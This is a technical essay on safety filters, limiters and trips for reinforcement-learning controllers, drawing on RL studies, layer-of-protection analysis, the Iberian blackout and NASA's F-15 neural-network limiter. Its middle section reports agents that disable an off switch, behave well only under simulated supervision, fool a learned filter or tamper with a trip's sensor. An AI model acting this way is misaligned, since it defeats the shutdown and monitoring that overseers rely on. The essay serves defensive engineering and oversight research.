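For example, a cart starts at square 0 of a row numbered 0 to 6 and has to stop at 6, just before a drop. A slow move takes it forward one square and a fast move two, but a fast move that reaches or passes 6 sends it over the edge. Each move scores −1, stopping at 6 scores +10, and going over the edge scores −100. The limiter stops the cart at 6 whenever it would otherwise go over, using an emergency brake that the controller can't apply.

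| Plan | Score with the limiter | Score if the limiter fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two fast moves, then two slow ones | 6 | 6 |
| Three fast moves | 7 | −103 |

A controller that trains behind this limiter learns not to slow down, because slowing down loses it a point. The limiter then has to act on every run. If the limiter fails one time in 1,000, the cart goes over the edge about once in 1,000 runs. With a controller that brakes for itself and needs the limiter on one run in 100, the cart would go over about once in 100,000 runs.

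A few limiter failures during training don't correct the habit. If the limiter fails on a fraction *f* of runs, three fast moves earn 7 − 110*f* on average, which is above 6 as long as *f* is below 1 in 110. A penalty for each intervention can correct the habit if it exceeds what the controller gains by letting the limiter stop the cart. With a penalty of 0.5, three fast moves earn 6.5. With a penalty of 2 they earn 5, and the controller learns to slow down. On a real plant, nobody knows beforehand how large the penalty has to be.

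Recording only the commands carried out has a less predictable effect, because the result depends on the learner's starting estimates. A simple learner keeps an estimated score for each command in each square. Its estimate for a fast move from square 4 never changes, because the limiter never allows that move. If all the estimates start at 0, the controller learns to move slowly from square 4, since the estimate for a slow move rises to 8. If they start at 20, it keeps requesting fast moves throughout training.

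### Controllers tested without their filters

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers on the pendulum and on a spacecraft docking task in two and three dimensions. For docking they used switching filters and barrier filters, each in a version with a safe region defined in advance and a version that simulated a fallback. They trained ten controllers with different random seeds for each set-up, then tested every controller 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

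The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must arrive within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres a second. It is also subject to a distance-based speed limit like that of Dunlap and colleagues. The results below are for PPO in two dimensions, with a barrier filter whose safe region was defined in advance.

| Training | Docked with the filter | Docked without it | Steps per run that broke a limit, without the filter |
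|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 61% | 37% | 126 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking limits | 68% | 69% | 1.2 |
| Filter, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 127 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 93% | 80% | 153 |

Controllers trained behind the filter without a penalty docked most often when the filter was on and least often when it was off. The penalised controllers depended little on the filter for docking, but without it they broke a limit on 153 steps in an average run of 391 steps. They had learned to dock while relying on the filter to enforce the speed limit.

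The penalty may have been too small. It subtracted 0.001 from the reward for each step on which the filter intervened. An average run had 199 such steps, for a total penalty of about 0.2, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. Controllers trained without a filter lost at least 0.1 for each step above the maximum speed. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for later work.

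How much controllers depended on the filter also varied with the type of filter, the task and the random seed. With a switching filter whose region was defined in advance, penalised controllers docked on 88 per cent of runs with the filter and 89 per cent without it, and broke a limit on about one step a run. With a switching filter that simulated a fallback, turning the filter off cut the success rate from 73 to 46 per cent in two dimensions but caused no such fall in three. Even within one set-up, only some random seeds produced dependent controllers. Controllers trained with SAC seldom docked at all, so their docking results are little help in judging whether off-policy training reduces dependence.

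Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without a filter and penalising limit violations. If the plant has to stay safe during training, they recommend using a filter and penalising its interventions. They rank the methods by how well the controller performs without the filter. This is strict for a controller that will always have a filter, but it is the right test of the behaviour the trip will have to handle if the limiter fails.

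They also tried to replicate earlier comparisons in which safe training methods appeared to improve performance. Some of those comparisons had given the safe methods easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. After they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

### Performance with the filter in place

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ask how well a controller does when the filter stays on. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, behind a filter that plans several commands ahead. The controller's reward was

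*r* − α‖*u*<sub>des</sub> − *u*<sub>act</sub>‖²,

where *r* is the ordinary reward and α the weight of the penalty. Because the size of the correction is squared, small corrections cost the controller little. They also started each training run from a state that the filter could keep safe. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without it | Training steps that broke a limit |
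|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, best penalty for breaking limits | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |

Adding the filter after training lowered the unpenalised controllers' scores by a tenth. Training behind the filter avoided most of that loss, but its lead over the best unfiltered method was only 4 points, with standard deviations of about 14. The penalty's weight, α, mattered much more. Raising it from 1 to 10 lowered the score by about 3 points with the filter on and raised it by about 180 with the filter off. The heavier penalty therefore gives useful protection against losing the filter for little loss of score, but the protection is incomplete, because every controller still broke limits when it flew without the filter.

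On a real drone, the best controller trained with a filter averaged 316 out of a possible 375 over five flights. A controller trained with a penalty for breaking limits averaged 312, and one trained with neither averaged 264. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from teaching the controller about the limits in some way, and little from the filter itself.

Filtering had a clearer effect on training. Each simulated step took about five times as long, but the controllers needed only 40% as many steps to pass a score of 200, so training to that score took roughly twice as much computing time. The tradeoff is worthwhile on a real plant, where steps are slow and exceeding a limit can break equipment.

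*Learning When to Act* (2026) also reports a benefit from filtering. Its controllers choose both a command and how long to hold it, and longer intervals are better because they need less communication. Training without the filter and its penalty shortened the average interval from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart that balances a pole. The comparison removes the filter and the penalty together, so it can't separate their effects. In another version with a fixed interval, the filter intervened on 80.6 per cent of the pendulum's steps and performance fell to that of a conventional controller. The learned controller was contributing very little in that version, which readers could easily miss if they saw only a good score with the filter on.

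### When a filter costs nothing

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not reduce final performance at all. Let *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*) be the commands that keep the plant in its largest possible safe set from state *s*. A perfect filter φ always returns a command from this set, and it never changes a command that is already in it:

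φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* for every *a* in *A*<sub>safe</sub>(*s*).

Behind such a filter, the controller can make the plant do everything that is safe and nothing else. The best it can achieve is therefore the best that any safe controller could achieve. The proof also requires that

- every training run starts in a state from which the plant can be kept safe;
- the plant's behaviour, the reward rule and the filter don't change over time, and rewards are bounded;
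- the same filter stays in place after training.

The result describes the controller that training converges toward, so it applies in practice only if training gets close to the best controller for the filtered plant.

The theorem can hold even if the controller depends completely on the filter. Suppose the cart's limiter turned dangerous fast moves into slow ones and had no special brake. The best score would then be 6 with or without the limiter, as the theorem requires. But with the limiter in place, action aliasing would make a fast request from square 4 earn the same as a slow one, so the controller would gain nothing by slowing down. The proof covers the controller only when it is paired with the filter.

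A perfect filter is also the hardest condition to meet. Oh and colleagues note that the standard exact method doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables, and their simulated car benchmark provides more than 40 observations, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version directly estimated whether the car was safe and allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods. The other simulated a fallback that brought the car to a stop and allowed no violations. Controllers trained behind either version scored as well as the unfiltered ones or better, so an imperfect filter can be permissive enough, at least on simple tasks where the car is safe once it stops.

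An overcautious limiter lowers the best score the controller can reach. If the limiter forbids the cart to move fast from square 2 onwards, the best plan takes five moves and earns 5 points, and further training cannot recover the lost point. A server hall changes gradually, which also violates the condition that nothing changes. If the engineers respond by lowering the limiter's threshold, the controller is no longer running behind the limiter it trained with.

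### Algorithms that ignore, avoid or work around overrides

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, assumes that the plant receives the command the controller chose. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their modified-action version adds a function

*P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | π, *s*),

the probability that the plant receives command *a* in state *s* when the controller is π. The function can describe a limiter, a person with an off switch or a worn motor. Since it depends on the whole of π, it can even describe a supervisor who inspects the controller before allowing a command.

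How a controller reacts to overrides depends on what its training algorithm assumes about the next command. Q-learning moves its estimate for a command towards

*r* + γ max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

the reward plus the discounted value of the best command in the next state. The maximum assumes that this best command will go through. If the software records the commands carried out, Q-learning therefore ignores overrides. The usual form of another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the command that the plant actually receives next, so states where overrides are common look worse and the controller learns to avoid them. Evolution strategies vary the whole controller and keep whatever scores best, including any way around the overrides.

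Langlois and Everitt tested these algorithms on two small grids. On one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. On the other, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random.

| Algorithm | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | yes | no |

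Q-learning left the off switch alone and drank the whisky because it can't distinguish a protective override from damage to itself. The designer can tell them apart and choose which command the software records in each case. If the software records the command the agent requested, the override is effectively part of the plant, and Q-learning adapts to it.

A controller that adapts to a limiter may learn to avoid triggering it without behaving more safely. In another test, Langlois and Everitt had a supervisor simulate the agent's behaviour before letting it do the real task. An agent trained with evolution strategies behaved well in the simulation and exploited a flaw in the reward in the real task. An agent trained with Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, and the supervisor caught it, so it earned less reward but made the flaw obvious. They also mention an earlier experiment in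 which an agent learned to fool a filter that was itself a trained network. In the server hall, a network that loses reward for each intervention might learn to blow cold air at the limiter's sensor.

*Discovering Agents* (2022), a later analysis of the same model, concludes that an agent generally does worse if it ignores how others can override its decisions. Training that is good at maximising reward should therefore produce a controller that takes the limiter into account in some way.

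An off switch calls for the opposite behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting a box indoors. If rain forces a person to shut it down on half its trips outside, a trip earns 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay indoors. Q-learning is already safely interruptible, and Sarsa can be made so if its updates use the command the controller would have chosen without the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which include PPO, are safely interruptible.

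These proofs are hard to apply to a limiter that guards a real plant. Q-learning ignores overrides only if the plant receives every command in every state again and again. Orseau and Armstrong arrange this by letting some interruptions fail at random, less and less often as training goes on. A limiter that never fails blocks the same commands every time, so the cart's learner never finds out what a fast move from square 4 would do. The results are more useful in simulation, where such a move does no damage.

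### Choosing a method and testing for dependence

With a good simulator, a designer can switch the limiter off in a random minority of training runs and penalise broken limits in every run. The controller then trains with the limiter's corrections but is also exposed to what happens without them. For the cart, switching the limiter off in slightly more than one run in 110 would be enough to make braking worthwhile. The measurements given to the controller must not reveal whether the limiter is on, or the controller may learn to brake only when it is off.

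Training on the real plant requires keeping the limiter on throughout and adding a penalty that grows with the size of each correction. The designer can train several controllers with different penalty weights and test each in simulation with and without the limiter. A sensible choice is the smallest weight at which the controller scores roughly the same in both tests and rarely breaks limits without the limiter. For the simulated drone, α = 10 met the first condition but not the second.

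A trip that ends a training run acts as a penalty even if the reward doesn't include one, because the controller receives no reward afterwards. This creates an incentive to avoid the trip by any available means, including making the trip's sensor give false readings. The trip should therefore use a sensor that the controller's commands can't easily influence.

To test for dependence, engineers should run the controller in simulation from the same starting states with the limiter on and off. They should compare how often it completes the task, how often it breaks a limit and by how much. Completion alone would have missed the docking controllers that ignored the speed limit. Counts of interventions can mislead in the other direction. Controllers that trained without a filter, but with a penalty for breaking limits, set off the barrier filter on 135 steps a run, yet broke a limit on only about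 one step when it was off. A barrier filter starts correcting well before the limit, so it intervenes often even with a careful controller. (Intervention counts are more useful for spotting changes once the controller is in service.)

Engineers should also make the limiter fail partway through some runs, while it is making a large correction, because the controller may then be in a state it has never had to handle alone. These runs need the trip and the fallback in place, since both have to cope with this failure. A trip threshold calculated for the worst possible command should hold however much the controller depends on the limiter, but one based on past records may not, because the limiter was working when those records were made. Dependence can vary with the random seed alone, so engineers have to repeat the tests after every retraining.

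## Checking that the layers work and do not fail together

The tests for dependence show how often a controller needs its limiter. Engineers also have to estimate how often harm will get past every layer. The chemical industry does this with layer of protection analysis, which in its simplest form is a multiplication:

rate of harm = rate of demands × failure probability of the limiter × failure probability of the trip

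Suppose the cooling network pushes its hall towards harm 10 times a year, the limiter fails on 10 per cent of these demands and the trip fails on 1 per cent. (These and all later figures for the hall are illustrative.) The result is

10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01 harmful events a year,

or one in a century. The limiter lets one demand a year through to the trip, and the trip misses one in 100 of those.

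The first factor depends on the controller, as with the cart that relied on its limiter to brake. A network that makes ten times as many demands causes harm ten times as often.

The last factor depends partly on how often the owners test the trip, because a trip seldom acts and a fault in it can stay hidden until the next test. If a fault develops once in 50 years on average and the owners test the trip once a year, each fault stays hidden for about six months, and the trip is out of order 1 per cent of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to less than 0.1 per cent.

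### A fault that disables both layers

The multiplication is valid only if the trip is no more likely to fail when the limiter has failed than at any other time. Suppose instead that one shared fault disables both layers on 0.5 per cent of demands. Each layer's total failure rate stays the same, so separate tests of the limiter and the trip would show no difference. The limiter now fails for reasons of its own on 9.5 per cent of demands and the trip on 0.5 per cent. Both fail on

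0.005 + (0.095 × 0.005) / 0.995 ≈ 0.0055

of demands. (The division is needed because the separate failures can occur only on the 99.5 per cent of demands without the shared fault.) That makes about 0.055 harmful events a year, or one in 18 years, which is over five times the first estimate. The trip still fails on only 1 per cent of all demands, but it fails on 5.5 per cent of those that the limiter has missed.

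| Arrangement | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.010 |
| Shared fault on 0.5% of demands | 0.055 |
| The same, with the limiter's total failure rate halved to 5% | 0.052 |
| The same, with the shared fault halved to 0.25% instead | 0.032 |
| Independent trip that fails on 3% of demands | 0.030 |
| Every trip failure coincides with a limiter failure | 0.100 |

Improving the limiter or adding a third layer that shares the fault would help little, because the shared fault alone causes 0.05 harmful events a year. A trip that fails three times as often but shares nothing with the limiter is better than the original trip.

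A shared fault of this size is easy to overlook, since 0.5 per cent of 10 demands a year is one event in 20 years. It could happen if the network, the limiter and the trip all use the same temperature sensor, and that sensor sticks at a low reading once in that time. The network would then cool the hall too little, creating the demand, and the same false reading would disable both the limiter and the trip.

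### When a layer counts as independent

An engineer should therefore count a layer in the multiplication only if it can prevent the harm by itself and doesn't rely on anything whose failure could have caused the demand or disabled another layer. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics and software, requires a common-cause analysis to support a claim of independence. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) quotes the standard's rule that designers must take effective defensive measures wherever they find a credible way for one fault to spread. The standard gives no formula for combining protective techniques in software, so someone has to judge whether the measures are enough.

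Software makes this judgement harder because copies of a program don't wear out separately. Two identical relays may fail years apart, but an input that triggers a fault in one copy of a program will trigger it at the same moment in any other copy that receives it. Ashmore and colleagues describe how the Ariane 5 rocket was lost after a number grew too large for the software in its inertial reference system. The backup, which had the same hardware and software, had just shut down for the same reason. At NATS, the British air traffic control company, a latent fault shut down a flight server and then its standby, disrupting up to 1,900 flights.

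Writing the program twice gives limited protection because both versions can contain the same fault. In one experiment that Ashmore and colleagues review, 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements. After every program had passed its acceptance tests, a larger set of tests found more shared faults than independent mistakes would have produced. Ashmore and colleagues point out that students may not be typical of professional teams. But any two teams will make the same mistake if they work from the same wrong specification. In the server hall, if harm begins at 38 °C and the specification gives 40 °C, both layers will act too late even if they work as specified.

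A more promising approach is to have the second layer do the job in a different way. A thermostat that compares one temperature with a threshold can make few of the mistakes a neural network makes. An older version of the controller can also serve as a fallback, unless the newer version corrected a safety fault.

Checking the output also helps, but it has limits. In an experiment on a naval command system of about 8,000 lines, the software tested each result and, if the result failed, went back and tried another version of the routine. This dealt with 165 of 222 potential failures, about 74 per cent.

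### What learned controllers share with their guards

A learned controller and its layers can have more in common than a wiring diagram shows.

| What they share | How one fault defeats both | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor | The reading freezes at 27 °C while the hall warms | Give the trip its own sensor, from another maker |
| A state estimate | The software that combines the readings smooths away a real rise | Feed the trip a raw measurement |
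| Training data | The records contain no heatwave, so the network and a learned monitor both misjudge one | Base one layer on physics or a fixed threshold |
| A base model | The monitor is a copy of the controller and has the same blind spots | Use a simple rule, or a different model trained on different data |

The problems in the third and fourth rows are the hardest to notice, because the two components may run on separate computers and still make the same errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the results of actions, warns of this when one system both proposes behaviour and scores it. In its hypothetical example, a robot approaches a hidden obstacle, but its internal state no longer records where the obstacle is. The model predicts a clear path, so the planner chooses it. A monitor that used the same internal state would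 approve the plan.

Correlation between failures matters more as designers add layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they were perfectly correlated. A single technique that fails 1 per cent of the time would then be more reliable than all ten combined.

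Dung and Mai assess seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods fit easily into today's standard training process: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and letting a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. These three share almost all their weaknesses because they are built on the same process. Six of the seven methods could fail if a system generalized from its training in a dangerous way.

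This is weak evidence about limiters and trips, since the comparison is theoretical and covers methods of training and design, not monitoring during operation. Dung and Mai call it exploratory. But designers of runtime layers face a similar temptation, because the easiest monitor to build is often another copy of the model it has to monitor.

The University of York's *Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance on autonomous vehicles, advises designers not to assume that learned components fail independently, and to base estimates of correlation on experimental data where possible. For the hall, engineers could simulate the same 1,000 demands twice, once with only the limiter active and once with only the trip. If the limiter fails on 100 demands and the trip on 10, both should fail on about one of the same demands if their failures are independent. Both would fail on six by chance less than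 once in 1,000 such experiments, so that result should lead the engineers to look for a shared cause. The simulation can reveal only causes that it includes, and few simulators include the layers' shared power supply.

### Ramps, disabled layers and frozen sensors

A coordination test has to show which layers act, in what order, and how far the plant's state moves in the meantime. The basic tests below are for the server hall, where the limiter is set at 32.5 °C, the trip is set at 36 °C and the temperature rises by at most 2 °C a minute.

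| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Slow ramp, 0.1 °C a minute | The limiter acts near 32.5 °C and holds the hall there; the trip does not act |
| Fastest ramp, 2 °C a minute | The limiter acts first and the hall peaks at about 34.8 °C; the trip does not act |
| Fastest ramp with the limiter disabled | The trip hands the cooling to the thermostat and the hall peaks at about 39 °C |
| Fastest ramp with the limiter's sensor frozen at 27 °C | The trip acts on its own sensor, and an alarm reports that the sensors disagree |
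| Fastest ramp with the trip's sensor frozen at 27 °C | The limiter holds the hall, and the same alarm sounds |

The slow ramp mainly checks the thresholds, because delays hardly matter when the hall warms by only 0.1 °C per minute. It also keeps the reading near the threshold for a long time, so small fluctuations might keep resetting a timer. The fastest ramp checks the response times. The peaks in the table assume accurate sensors, so they are 0.5 °C lower than the worst cases calculated earlier. If the sensors are accurate and the hall reaches 35.3 °C with the limiter working, something is slower than the engineer assumed.

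The engineer has to disable the limiter to test the trip, because a working limiter hides a broken trip. The frozen-sensor tests catch a fault that ordinary input checks miss, since a sensor stuck at 27 °C still gives a plausible reading. If neither layer acts when one sensor freezes, the layers share a part that the drawings may not show. The engineer can check for other parts the layers might share, such as a clock, a network connection or a power supply, by disabling them one at a time.

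Before the servers arrive, the owners can produce the ramp with electric heaters. Once the servers are running, the owners won't want to heat the room to 39 °C, so they can feed a false temperature signal into the controls instead. The false signal tests the logic and the hand-over, but it bypasses the sensor and its 15-second lag, so the sensor needs a separate test.

After each test, the engineer reads the log to see which layer acted first. The log should record when each reading crossed its threshold, when each timer started and stopped, and when the command to the fans changed. A trip timer that ran for 18 of its 20 seconds is a near miss, even if the test passed.

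All the entries need one clock that is accurate enough for the events being compared. Timing was a problem for investigators of the Iberian blackout. According to Modern Power Systems, measurements put the grid at 435.4 kilovolts when a line near Badajoz tripped, but because of how the instruments calculate and time-stamp their readings, the trip may already have affected that figure.

### How many demands are enough

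If a trip fails on 1 per cent of demands, the probability that it handles *n* demands in a row is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. So 299 demands without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. If the trip fails once, the total needed rises to 473. For the limiter, 29 demands without a failure give the same confidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent.

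In service, the hall's trip is needed about once a year, so 299 demands would take three centuries. Simulating them would take about 50 hours if each ramp takes ten minutes. It takes 2,995 demands without a joint failure to show directly that both layers fail together on less than 0.1 per cent of demands, as independence would imply.

The demands must differ. Replaying an identical ramp 299 times in software amounts to one test, because the same program gives the same answer to the same input. The engineer should vary the rate of rise, starting temperature, load and sensor errors so that each condition appears about as often as it would in service. Even then, the result applies only to demands like those in the sample, and a newly trained network may produce kinds of demand that nobody thought to include.

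A long operating record is similarly limited as evidence of safety. In 2020 all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it landed in Taipei, disabling the automatic brakes, the thrust reversers and the ground spoilers. The crew braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet from the end of the runway. Ashmore and colleagues note that the software had supported more than 8.7 million flights with no other event like it. By the same calculation as for the trip, a clean record of that length rules out only failure rates above about one in 3 million flights.

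### Signs of trouble in service

The clearest warning is a trip with no limiter action before it. The limiter may have failed, its threshold may be above the trip's, or the temperature may have risen too fast for the limiter to act first. The trip may also have acted on a false reading. Each cause needs a different repair, so the owners should find the cause before they reset the trip.

Long periods at the limit are less urgent but easier to ignore. If the hall's limiter was active for 1 per cent of hours last summer and 15 per cent this summer, in similar weather, the network has changed, the load has grown or the filters have clogged.

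A long period with no limiter action can also be a sign of a fault. If demands arrive at random at a rate of 10 a year, the chance of no demands in six months is less than 1 per cent. If the log shows no action in that time, the network may have improved or the limiter may have stopped working, so someone should run a ramp test.

Repeated resets usually mean that people are treating the trip as a nuisance. The number of trips also tests the original estimate. The hall's analysis assumed that the limiter would let one demand a year through. At that rate, the probability of four justified trips in a year is about 2 per cent. If that many occur, the owners should recalculate the rate of harm with a higher demand rate or a less reliable limiter, rather than raise the trip threshold, which would only hide the evidence.

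### Checking again after a change

Under requirement R2 of PRC-019, in the version NERC adopted in 2013, generator owners must check coordination again within 90 calendar days of identifying or making a change that affects it. The standard lists as examples changes to the voltage regulator, protection settings or components, the generator's capability and its main transformer. A repeat check more than 30 days late is a severe violation.

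A deadline of 90 days after the event is too late for a learned controller. In that time the hall would face two or three demands with its layers possibly in the wrong order, and a network retrained every week would change about 12 times before anyone had to check the first change. The draft third version from NERC (2023) fits better because it requires the study before the change and allows the 90 days only for updating the paperwork after the generator returns to service.

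The tests to repeat depend on what changed. New servers alter the fastest rise, so the engineer should recheck the thresholds and both fast ramps. New weights don't change the trip's wiring or delays, but they can change how often demands occur and what they look like, so the engineer should repeat the simulated demands with the new network and compare the number of joint failures with the earlier count. A software update that changes the network, the limiter and the trip at the same time needs the most careful checking, because it can put the same new fault in all three. Updating one layer at a time, with a test after each update, avoids this.

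### Trips that act too early: the Iberian blackout

The multiplication includes only failures to act, but trips can also cause harm by acting too early. NERC found a mild form of this in western North America, where protection settings caused some solar and other inverter-based plants to drop offline after grid faults, even when the faults had cleared normally. In Spain on 28 April 2025, early trips helped cause further trips.

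The link between them was reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields and does no net work. Supplying it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, notes that most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that generates 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power (illustrative figures) absorbs only 10 when its output halves, and none after it trips. Rules had long required the plants to be able to control voltage, which would in effect have been an inner layer, but nobody was using that capability.

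In the half-hour before the blackout, operators damped two sets of oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. At 12:32 the 400-kilovolt grid was still below 420 kilovolts. The sequence below is based on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and the panel's briefing on its findings, with details from Power Magazine and Modern Power Systems.

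| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; smaller wind and solar units lose another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, with 355 MW behind it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
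| 12:33:21 | The remaining alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

Power Magazine reports that more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation went offline in about 78 seconds, including about 2 gigawatts in the last 21 seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the remaining plants and pushed them closer to their own trip thresholds.

The thresholds left almost no room for this. Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The gap between permitted operation and permitted disconnection was 5 kilovolts at most, or about 1 per cent. The plants with thresholds below the required levels, or with no delay, had even less room. ENTSO-E concludes that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did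 not suit the grid's needs. The *Iberian Peninsula Blackout Report* by Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, likewise finds that some settings reduced output when the units could safely have stayed connected.

The first large trip shows that it matters where a relay measures voltage. The relay near Granada measured the 220-kilovolt side of the transformer, while the 400-kilovolt side was still within even the stricter 420-kilovolt limit that applies elsewhere in Europe. ENTSO-E also reports that voltage control in some local networks between plants and the main grid was poorly matched to the grid's needs.

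Some conventional generators also contributed by absorbing less reactive power than the rules required. Operators had to manually switch shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly pulled the voltage down. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia from heavy spinning machines would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

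Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, also blames an accumulation of circumstances that it says went far beyond the usual requirement that a grid survive the loss of any one element. It has an interest in that conclusion because it was responsible for controlling the voltage, and the expert panel listed the slow, manual operation of the reactors among the causes.

The outermost layer, automatic load shedding, made the wrong kind of correction. Disconnecting customers reduces the power the lines carry, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. The layer worked as intended, but it was designed for a shortage of generation.

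A layer of protection analysis for any one of these solar plants would have recorded its trip as a success, because the relay protected the equipment behind it. The relays had separate owners and no common hardware, but they shared a grid, and each trip placed a demand on the others. A simpler case occurred in North Macedonia three weeks later, when grid voltage above 420 kilovolts tripped every transformer between the 400- and 110-kilovolt networks (ENTSO-E, 2026). Server halls that share a chilled-water supply could have the same weakness. If a trip in one hall makes its thermostat turn the cooling to full, the water gets warmer for the others, so the owners need to test the halls together as well as separately.

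The Iberian panel recommends that grid operators check the protection settings after every unexpected generator trip in normal operation. A plant that disconnects alone under those conditions does little damage, and its log may show a wrong threshold or a missing delay that somebody can correct before a disturbance reaches all the plants at once.

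## Learned controllers that have run physical systems behind layered limits

In 2006 NASA flew neural networks on a modified F-15. Its engineers published the thresholds and delays of the limiter that guarded the networks, so readers can work out how the layers would respond to a given fault.

The networks' purpose was to help a pilot keep control of a damaged aircraft. The main controller compared the aircraft's motion with the motion the pilot had asked for, and moved the control surfaces to reduce the difference. If a surface jammed, some difference remained, and three small networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, learned to correct it. They did this during the flight by adjusting their weights 80 times a second. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the rule as

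Δ*W* = −*G*(*U*<sub>err</sub>*B*<sub>a</sub> + *L*|*U*<sub>err</sub>|*W*)Δ*t*,

where *W* stands for the weights, *U*<sub>err</sub> for the remaining error and *B*<sub>a</sub> for the network's inputs. *G* sets the speed of learning, and the term with *L* pulls the weights back towards zero so that they don't grow without end. The pitch network had only seven weights. Engineers also capped the size of the weights and made the networks ignore errors up to 20 per cent larger than those they had seen in fairly brisk flying with no failure.

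### A trip that came too late

The networks ran on a single computer with no backup, although the flight controls had four redundant channels. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues considered the worst likely failure to be a hardover, a sudden command that drives a control surface a long way and holds it there. The pilots insisted that disengaging the networks should never change the aircraft's acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

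The first safeguard was a trip on the aircraft's motion. It returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws if the angle of attack, turn rates, acceleration, speed, altitude or any of several other quantities left its permitted range. In a simulated pitch hardover, the trip disengaged the networks at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it on to about 10.5 g.

A lower trip threshold could not have kept the aircraft within the pilots' limit. Level flight is 1 g, so that limit was 3 g. To allow for an overshoot of 4.5 g, the threshold would have to be −1.5 g, which the aircraft already exceeds in level flight before the fault begins. An earlier trip would have had less momentum to counter, but the threshold had to stay above 4 g because the test programme included turns at 3 and 4 g.

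In a simulated roll hardover, the trip never acted, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. Larson and colleagues still judged the response unacceptable. Part of the explanation may be that the wider of their two sets of limits allowed 1 g sideways, twice what the pilots would accept.

### How the floating limiter works

NASA's engineers needed a layer that acted before the aircraft moved, so they built one that monitors the networks' commands. They put it in the flight control computers, separate from the computer that runs the networks.

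The commands are angular accelerations, in degrees per second squared. The limiter keeps a window around each command. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed. The window moves to centre itself on the command, but it moves slowly. If the command goes one way faster than the window for long enough, it reaches the edge, and three things happen:

- the limiter lets the command move only as fast as the window does;
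- the networks receive a signal to stop learning;
- a timer starts, and if it runs out, the conventional control laws take over.

The timer runs for 0.10 seconds (eight of the networks' calculation steps) in pitch and 0.25 seconds in roll and yaw. A command beyond a fixed outer range disengages the networks immediately.

After the crew has simulated a tail surface jammed 2 or 4 degrees from its normal position, the limiter's pitch settings are a window speed of 60 units a second and an outer range of 300 units. NASA lists the window's size as 52 units, which may be the distance from the centre to each edge.

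| Pitch command | Result |
|---|---|
| Swings between −40 and 40 several times a second | Passes unchanged |
| Rises to 200 at 50 units a second | Passes unchanged, because the window keeps up |
| Keeps rising at 80 units a second | Reaches the edge after 2.6 seconds; the networks disengage 0.1 seconds later |
| Jumps from 0 to 200 and stays there | The limiter passes 52 units, rising to 58; the networks disengage after 0.1 seconds |
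| Jumps from 0 to 400 | The networks disengage at once |

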